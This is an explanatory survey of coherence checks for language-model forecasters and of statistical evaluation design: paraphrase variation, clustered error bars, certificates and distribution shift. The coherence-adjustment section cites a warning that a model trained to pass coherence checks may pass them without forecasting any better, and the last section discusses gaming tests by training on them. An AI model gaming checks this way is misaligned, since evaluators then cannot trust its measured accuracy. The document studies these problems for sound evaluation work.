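In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) extended the forecasting tests that Fluri and colleagues had run on GPT-4. They collected 242 questions from forecasting websites and generated others from news articles, all about events after the models' training data ended. They then used GPT-4o to combine these into sets of related questions for ten checks. For checks that combine separate events, GPT-4o also scored how relevant the events were to each other, so that few sets combined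 unrelated events. They used another model call to reject sets that lacked the intended logical relation. The forecasters answered each question separately.

Their arbitrage measure uses a market whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves a price from p to p′ gains ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. In the rain example, moving the prices to about 0.55 and 0.45 gains about 0.01 either way. Paleka and colleagues count any gain of at least 0.01 as a violation. For forecasts a and b on an event and its negation, the gain is

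−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

Errors count for more when forecasts are near 0 or 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a sum of 1 by 0.1, but they allow a gain of about 0.057.

Their frequentist measure allows for noise. They imagine a forecaster who estimates each probability by simulating the world 400 times, and they count a conflict between forecasts as a violation only if this sampling would produce one at least that large less than about 1% of the time. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.59 for its negation just pass.

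By the arbitrage measure, OpenAI's o1-mini violated the negation law on more than half of the pairs. The table shows the correlation between forecasters' average violations and their Brier scores. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters were less accurate.

| Check | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
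| Equivalence | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: error rate on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

Under the frequentist measure, the correlations for all ten checks together were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. But the study compared at most 15 combinations of model and prompt, so the best of the ten checks may have a high correlation partly by chance. In the last row, a general knowledge test predicted forecasting accuracy almost as well as the combined arbitrage measure did, so some of the correlation may arise because stronger models are better at both forecasting and coherence.

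### How coherent are newer models?

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in each of four ranges or in combinations of them. This gave 14 events, and they asked about each one in a separate session.

The average guaranteed gain ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. So for Mistral's model, at least one of the 14 probabilities was typically off by about 0.2. Brier scores differed far less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranked the models similarly to guaranteed gain, with a correlation of 0.91. Some models' training data may have included the test period. Memorized outcomes would make a model both accurate and coherent, which could inflate this correlation.

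GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, was sensitive to irrelevant remarks. It became less coherent when the person asking mentioned having had coffee, and much less coherent when they said their gut feeling was around 70%. Randomness doesn't explain its incoherence, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. Its incoherence almost disappeared when a single prompt covered all 14 events.

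This may help explain a more favourable result in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which found that most models gave highly consistent probabilities to the possible outcomes of an event. A model that considers the outcomes together can make their probabilities add up. Users who ask about related events in separate conversations don't get that benefit.

### The case for using coherence in place of accuracy

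We can check forecasts about 2040 for coherence now, even though we can't yet compute their Brier scores. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 sets of related questions that resolve by or in 2028. GPT-4o violated the negation law on 49% of the relevant sets and the conditional law on 66%. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B about a single trading day two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed gain was between 0.007 and 0.008, several times higher than for the next day.

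The argument for treating such results as evidence about accuracy is partly solid and partly speculative. The solid part is that if forecasts are incoherent, at least one must be wrong. Moving them to the nearest coherent forecasts, measured by squared distance, also lowers their total squared error whatever happens. In the rain example, changing the forecasts from 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the total from 0.41 to 0.405 if it rains and from 0.61 to 0.605 if it doesn't.

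More coherent forecasters have been more accurate on questions that have already resolved, but it is speculative that they will also be more accurate on distant ones. *Latent Coherence* (2026) adds evidence from within individual models. It tests whether a model's probability for an event matches the weighted average of its probabilities under each possible condition, and separates lasting conflicts from noise due to rewording. In every model tested, large conflicts were a sign of inaccurate answers. An evaluator could use such conflicts to decide which forecasts to distrust.

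### Coherent forecasts can all be wrong

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. A forecaster who takes every probability from the same table of past frequencies and ignores the news is also coherent. Answering 0.5 to everything is incoherent, but it passes seven of the ten checks used by Paleka and colleagues. It fails the conditional-probability checks, which may be one reason those checks are better indicators of accuracy.

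Paleka and colleagues also tried to make GPT-4o-mini more accurate by making it more coherent. For each question, their program wrote the related questions needed to apply the law (one for negation or equivalence, three for total probability) and asked the model all of them. It then adjusted the forecasts until they allowed no arbitrage, and returned the adjusted forecast for the original question. The table gives results on the news questions after four rounds of adjustment, where lower numbers are better. "Total probability" is the weighted-average law that *Latent Coherence* tests.

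| | No adjustment | Negation | Equivalence | Total probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation violations | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Conditional violations | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

Adjusting for negation nearly eliminated violations of the negation law but made the forecasts less accurate and less coherent overall. The other two adjustments helped a little. Paleka and colleagues conclude that the method doesn't reliably improve accuracy, and warn that a model trained to pass coherence checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better.

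### How forcing coherence spreads an error

An adjustment that lowers the total error can still make a correct forecast wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a candidate forecast to have a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1 point and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5. The nearest coherent forecasts are 0.45 for both. If the true chances are 0.40 and 0.30, the adjustment improves the second forecast but moves the first away from the correct value.

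Yuan and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with web search on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of real events. The model's Brier score was 0.152 on the original questions and 0.176 on their negations, an average of 0.164. Averaging each forecast with the one implied by its negation lowers this average error by a quarter of the mean squared gap between the two forecasts, as with the ratings of mirrored chess positions. The mean squared gap was 0.047, so the new score would be about 0.164 − 0.012 = 0.152. Averaging would make the forecasts obey the negation law without making them more accurate on the original questions.

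Their own method gives a smaller language model all the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with GPT-5.1's reasoning for each, and trains it to revise them. Training rewards accuracy and penalizes incoherence. The table compares this method with others by showing how each changes the results relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts. "Sum violations" are failures of the probabilities to add up to 1, and "order violations" are failures of the consequence law.

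| Method | Brier score | Sum violations | Order violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained reviser | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Same, without the penalty for incoherence | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Same, without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to make its forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs per question | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |

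The penalty for incoherence made the forecasts much more coherent but had no significant effect on accuracy. Access to the reasoning improved accuracy a great deal and coherence only slightly. The most coherent forecasts in the table include the least accurate ones, so a ranking by coherence would be misleading once developers start enforcing coherence.

Models may soon be trained for coherence. In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews proposes using coherence to train models as well as to evaluate them. Training for accuracy can also improve coherence, but not on every law of probability. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on the outcomes of past events reduced arbitrage by 15% on Paleka and colleagues' long-term questions, although the model's forecasts for negations became less consistent.

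### Logical induction

Coherence is far more demanding for mathematical statements, because all provable statements are logically equivalent. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a coherent forecaster must be as sure of this as of 1 + 1 = 2. Full coherence would therefore require knowing every theorem. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, propose a weaker requirement for a forecaster with limited time:

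1. On each day n, the forecaster publishes prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical statements. A share in a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true.
2. A slow proof search publishes the theorems it has found so far.
3. Traders buy and sell at the published prices. Each trader is a program that chooses its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.
4. A trader exploits the forecaster if its possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. We value its shares in every way that the published theorems still allow.

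A logical inductor is a forecaster that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every proof search. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation, calls the result a partial solution to the problem of reasoning without knowing all the consequences of one's beliefs.

The amounts traded must change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, a statement such as "this statement's price is below 0.5" would have no stable price, since a trader could buy it whenever its price is below 0.5 and sell it otherwise.

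The requirement implies that the gap between the prices of any two provably equivalent statements must shrink to zero. For example, suppose a statement and its double negation have different prices. A trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, trading a number of shares equal to the gap. If the gap is 0.1, the trader gains 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 without risk. If the gap were at least 0.1 on infinitely many days, the trader's gains would have no limit, which the requirement rules out.

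This also works for an infinite list of pairs, if an efficient program can generate it. The triangle recipe produces such a list, pairing "this formula has a solution" with "this network has a small enough cover". The prices that a logical inductor assigns on day n to the two statements in the nth pair converge as n grows, even if deciding either statement would take much longer.

Logical inductors also become accurate, because traders can profit from a wrong price when a proof arrives. The price of every provable statement therefore approaches 1. A coherence check on forecasts for 2040 lacks this feedback because the outcomes aren't known yet.

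The logical induction criterion doesn't limit the gap between the prices of equivalent statements on any particular day. Suppose a forecaster prices a statement at 0.9 and its double negation at 0.1 for the first billion days. The trader gains 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a day, or 640 million in total. That total is finite, so the forecaster is still a logical inductor if its prices are good enough from then on. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm has poor convergence bounds and call it impractical.

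## How should an evaluation be designed so that its result holds beyond its exact questions?

An evaluator who wants a result to hold beyond the test has to specify which questions and wordings the result should cover, and then sample from them. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (the score on a fixed set of questions) from generalized accuracy (the score across all similar questions). Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because estimates of generalized accuracy include the added uncertainty from which questions happened to be in the test.

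### Which accuracy to estimate

Suppose a model answers 100 questions in two wordings. It gets questions 1 to 10 wrong in the first wording and questions 11 to 20 wrong in the second. Its average accuracy and its accuracy in the worse wording are both 90%, but it gets only 80% of the questions right in both wordings. If it got the same ten questions wrong each time, all three figures would be 90%.

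| Quantity | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Average over wordings | Many people ask in their own words, and the total number of errors matters |
| Accuracy in the best wording | A developer will put every question into one fixed prompt and can choose it |
| Accuracy in the worst wording | Someone else will choose the prompt, and the product must still work |
| Share of questions right in every wording | Each person must get the right answer however they ask, as with tax advice |

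Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, tested 20 models on 39 tasks, often with around 200 wordings of the instructions. They recommend the average score across wordings for developers presenting a new model and the maximum for those building one application. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B had the highest maximum of any model, 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15%.

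The worst score keeps falling as a tester tries more wordings, so *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses quantiles instead. The 5% quantile is the accuracy that about 95% of wordings reach or exceed. Testing more wordings makes the estimate more precise without steadily lowering it.

The best score among several wordings tends to be too high. Suppose 20 wordings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a tester tries each on a different sample of 100 questions. The highest score will be about 87% by luck alone. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore advise testing the chosen wording on new questions. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) finds that even with 200 examples, the prompt that won most often typically came first in at most 60% of repeated evaluations.

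### Sampling wordings and checking them

An evaluation could specify its distribution of wordings as "rewrites by this model with this instruction" or "messages from last month's users". *Hallucination-R1* (2026) instead searches for paraphrases that expose unstable factual answers, which helps find failures but doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

Automatic paraphrases vary in quality. People accepted 90% of those that Mizrahi and colleagues generated for one benchmark and 84% for another. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) audited 50 paraphrases from each of three models, and the share that kept the meaning was 96% for one model, 78% for another and 62% for the third.

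Even a 5% share of faulty paraphrases can distort a flip rate, the share of paraphrases on which the model's answer changes. If the true rate on valid paraphrases is f and the rate on faulty ones is g, the measured rate is

0.95f + 0.05g.

When a fault changes the correct answer, a model that reads carefully should change its answer too, so g may be close to 1. A true flip rate of 4% would then be measured as 8.8%. A less careful model with a true flip rate of 6% might change its answer for only a fifth of the faults. Its measured rate would be 6.7%, so it would look more consistent than the careful model.

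We can subtract the effect of faulty paraphrases if we know their share, but a small audit doesn't measure that share precisely. If 5 of 100 checked paraphrases are faulty, the 95% confidence interval for the share runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. With a measured flip rate of 8.8% and g = 1, the true flip rate could be anywhere from 0 to 7.3%. Finding 50 faults among 1,000 paraphrases would narrow the range for the true rate to 2.4%–5.3%.

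*FormInv* (2026) reduces how much a person has to read by flagging paraphrases that most models fail. On MathCheck, a published benchmark, it flagged 4 of 129 groups as containing a mislabelled paraphrase, and removing them moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth. But the method may also flag valid wordings that are hard for every model, so a person should read the flagged paraphrases before removing them. *The Wording Effect* avoids this problem by checking every variation before testing any models.

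Model rankings often change little when some prompt paraphrases are invalid. When Mizrahi and colleagues removed the invalid ones, the order of the models hardly changed. But a single faulty prompt can account for most of the measured variation. For *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) wrote five prompts for MMLU. One accidentally omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%.

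### What 2,500 answers are worth

Five answers to one question carry less information than answers to five questions. If answers to the same question have a correlation of ρ and each question has m wordings, the variance of the average is larger than for independent answers by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

If 500 questions are each asked in five wordings and ρ = 0.8, the design effect is 4.2, so the 2,500 answers give about as much information as 595 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is 1.6 percentage points. Treating all the answers as independent would understate it as 0.8 points.

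*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the dependence from the answers themselves, so an evaluator doesn't need to know ρ in advance. For every pair of answers in the same group, the formula multiplies their deviations from the overall average and adds the products to the usual variance. On DROP, a benchmark with several questions about each passage, this correction tripled the standard error.

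Miller's other example, MGSM, reformulates 250 arithmetic problems by presenting each in ten languages. Accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. That implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28, so the 2,500 answers give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. Evaluators can compute clustered standard errors with the software library *evalci* (2026).

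Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested whether a pilot study can predict how much precision is lost when problems share templates. On GSM-Symbolic, whose templates each produce many versions of an arithmetic problem, scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. A pilot on 15 other questions gave ρ = 0.74 and predicted that the spread on the remaining questions would grow by a factor of 3.49, close to the measured factor of 3.52.

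The simple design effect gives only √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.77, because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates. The 100-template test used a large part of a limited supply, which made its score unusually stable, and Qiu's prediction corrects for this.

With few groups, even clustered methods can give intervals that are too narrow. With ten templates, nominal 95% intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time. Widening the ordinary intervals by the factor from the pilot raised coverage to 93–98%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual formulas also make error bars too small for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and offer Bayesian alternatives.

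### When to add questions and when to add wordings

In the example with 500 questions, unlimited wordings would raise the effective sample size only from 595 to 625 (500/0.8), so adding new questions usually helps more than adding wordings. This calculation assumes each question has its own paraphrases. If all the questions share a few templates, a harder template lowers every score at once, and adding questions can't average this out.

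Messing gives a formula for this case. In a simplified form, with N questions, V shared templates and R repeats of each combination, the variance of the average score is

question variance/N + template variance/V + interaction variance/(NV) + repeat variance/(NVR).

The interaction is how much a template's difficulty varies from question to question. The table applies the formula to an invented model with 80% accuracy. The templates' true scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, and question difficulty accounts for 80% of the variance between single answers.

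| Design | Answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, one template | 500 | 2.7 points |
| 2,500 questions, one template | 2,500 | 2.2 points |
| 500 questions, each in all five templates | 2,500 | 1.9 points |
| 2,500 questions, each in one of five templates | 2,500 | 1.2 points |

With a single template, the error can't fall below 2 points. The last design is the most precise because it spreads the answers over both questions and templates. But it can't measure the flip rate, which is how often a model changes its answer when a question is reworded, because that requires several wordings per question.

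In Messing's analysis of MMLU, questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the best plan was to use all the available questions before adding prompts. On a safety benchmark where language models judge the responses, the choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each halved the standard error at nine times the cost.

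PromptEval, a method from Maia Polo and colleagues, reduces the number of queries needed to evaluate a model with many templates. It tests only a small, balanced sample of the combinations of template and question. It then estimates the rest with a statistical model in which the chance of a right answer depends on the template's ease minus the question's difficulty. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the performance quantiles over 100 templates with as many queries as a full evaluation of two templates would take.

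This approach is poorly suited to estimating the share of questions answered correctly in every wording. The fitted model treats a template as easier or harder for all questions together, so it can't distinguish two templates that produce errors on the same ten questions from two that produce errors on different ones.

Later work mostly refines these methods. In *ReliableEval*, Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) estimate how many prompts a reliable result requires, and Messing extends them to judges and other parts of the grading process. The method of Mizrahi and colleagues remains sound for averaging over wordings, but evaluators no longer need to run every combination.

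### Measuring variation between runs

A model may give different answers to exactly the same text. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), differences between repeated runs accounted for 11% to 34% of the variance on a task about uses for plastic bottles. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats each data science prompt about 100 times to measure this variation, but two runs per wording are enough to separate it, on average, from the effect of wording.

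Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p in one wording and q in another. Two runs, one in each wording, disagree about correctness with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs in the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on the wording. The disagreement rate across wordings exceeds the average of the two same-wording rates by (p − q)². If verdicts differ on 10% of questions across wordings and on 6% within a wording, the average of (p − q)² over the questions is 0.04, so changing the wording typically changes the chance of a right answer by about 20 percentage points.

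Making a model deterministic doesn't necessarily make its score more precise. Miller considers true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model always gives its more probable answer, each chance becomes 0 or 1. The variation between runs disappears, but the variance between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce, triples from 1/12 to 1/4. Keeping the randomness and averaging four answers per question would halve the total variance.

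Asking each question several times helps most when comparing two models on the same questions, because differences in question difficulty partly cancel. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, finds that the remaining noise usually comes more from variation in the models' answers than from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging many answers to each problem lowered the smallest detectable difference between models from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

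### What a certificate covers

A model that fails on 1% of all reformulations has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 drawn independently at random. As with the linearity test, passing all 300 therefore puts the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. One failure among the 300 raises that limit to about 1.6%.

The 300 reformulations must be independent draws. If they are ten rewordings each of 30 questions, and the model always passes or fails all ten together, the evaluator has only 30 independent results and the limit is 9.5%. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. A developer who tests 20 versions, each with a failure rate of 1%, has a 63% chance that at least one passes all 300 checks.

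*Lumos* (2025) certifies language models in this way for a stated distribution of prompts. It uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which extend the calculation to any number of failures. The result doesn't cover a user who searches for a prompt that makes the model fail, since the distribution may give that prompt almost no probability.

*BEAVER* (2025) gives a different kind of certificate, which covers a single prompt. It explores possible responses and uses the model's probabilities to bound the chance that a response obeys a rule. If responses with a total probability of 0.90 obey the rule and others with a total of 0.04 break it, the true chance lies between 0.90 and 0.96. These bounds have no sampling error, but they don't apply to a reworded prompt.

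Plain sampling is not enough for very rare failures. If a model almost never produces harmful text, a sample will usually contain none, and the lower bound on the probability of harm is then zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) steers the model towards harmful responses to raise this bound while keeping it rigorous.

### Making a model invariant by construction

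Sometimes an engineer can remove the need for a test. A program can sort the options of a multiple-choice question alphabetically before the model sees them, so that every order produces the same prompt. Averaging the model's probabilities over all 24 orders of four options also removes any effect of order, but it takes 24 times as much computation.

In 2024, Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues changed how a language model processes a set of options so that its output is provably the same for every order. A language model normally tracks each word's position and uses earlier words when processing later ones. Their method gives every option the same starting position and processes each one without reference to the others.

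These methods apply only if the order is irrelevant. An option such as "both of the above" changes meaning when it moves. The methods also don't make the answers correct.

No comparable method covers all paraphrases, because nobody can list every wording of a question, and a program that converted them all to one standard text would first have to recognise which wordings mean the same thing. An evaluator can therefore skip the order test for a system whose method covers every order, but not the paraphrase test.

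### When the intended use differs from the test

Levin's domination condition requires that no question be more than c times as likely in use as in the test. An error rate of at most ε in the test then guarantees a rate of at most c·ε in use. With c = 10, the 300 passes that support a 1% limit in the test support only a 10% limit in use, and restoring the 1% limit takes about 3,000 passes. A test in one fixed wording gives every other wording zero probability, so no finite c covers users who write their own questions.

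The bound is often too pessimistic when we know where the errors are. In this invented test, the overall error rate is 2%.

| Subject | Share of test | Share of use | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 70% | 20% | 1% |
| Tables | 25% | 30% | 2% |
| Law | 5% | 50% | 16% |

Legal questions are ten times as common in use as in the test, so the bound is 20%. Weighting each subject's error rate by its share of questions in use gives an estimate of 8.8%. This estimate assumes that the legal questions in the test resemble those in use. It is also imprecise, because only 25 of the 500 test questions are about law. Four errors among 25 are compatible with a true rate between 5% and 36%, so the overall error rate in use could be from about 3% to 19%, even if the error rates for the other two subjects are exact.

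When questions aren't labelled by subject, we can train a classifier to distinguish test questions from real user questions, using equal numbers of each. If it gives a question a 90% chance of coming from users, and its probabilities are accurate, that question is about nine times as common in use as in the test. The most extreme ratios are the hardest to estimate because few test questions resemble those cases. A safer bound on the error rate in use counts every question whose ratio exceeds c as wrong. If such questions make up a share δ of use and the test error rate is ε, the bound is c·ε + δ. With ε = 1%, c = 10 and δ = 2%, it is 12%.

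Ignoring the difference can push the error rate far above its limit. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) studies models that answer only when their stated confidence exceeds a threshold. With thresholds chosen on school science questions to keep the error rate at or below 20%, all five models exceeded that limit on TruthfulQA, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

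The sampling plan can also create a mismatch. Qiu simulated tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. Some projects have far more tasks than others, and choosing projects with equal probability lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. Reweighting the tasks by difficulty removed most of this bias.

### When developers train on the consistency tests

After such training, a conflict between answers still proves an error, but agreement is weaker evidence of correctness. *RoParQ* (2025) trains models to handle paraphrased questions and measures inconsistency by how much accuracy varies across three wordings of each question. A model that answers all three wordings incorrectly therefore gets a perfect consistency score.

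Developers can exploit a test even without training on it. Messing cites evidence that 27 private variants of Llama 4 were tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and that only the best result was made public. On about 4,700 matches, if one language model judged the answers with one prompt, choosing the best of 27 equally good variants would add an expected 56 rating points. Averaging over three judges and five prompts would reduce the gain to 32. Averaging offers less protection against training on the site's data, which raised performance there by up to 112% without corresponding gains on other benchmarks.

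Hiding the test questions helps prevent models from memorising them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme, announced in July 2026, that tests models on datasets their developers can't see. But a developer can still train on the kinds of rewording the test uses, so the evaluator should also hold back some kinds of rewording. Suppose training lowers the flip rate from 20% to 2% on paraphrases, but only from 20% to 18% on questions turned into tables, which the developer didn't train on. For a user who will present questions in yet another form, 18% is the more realistic forecast.
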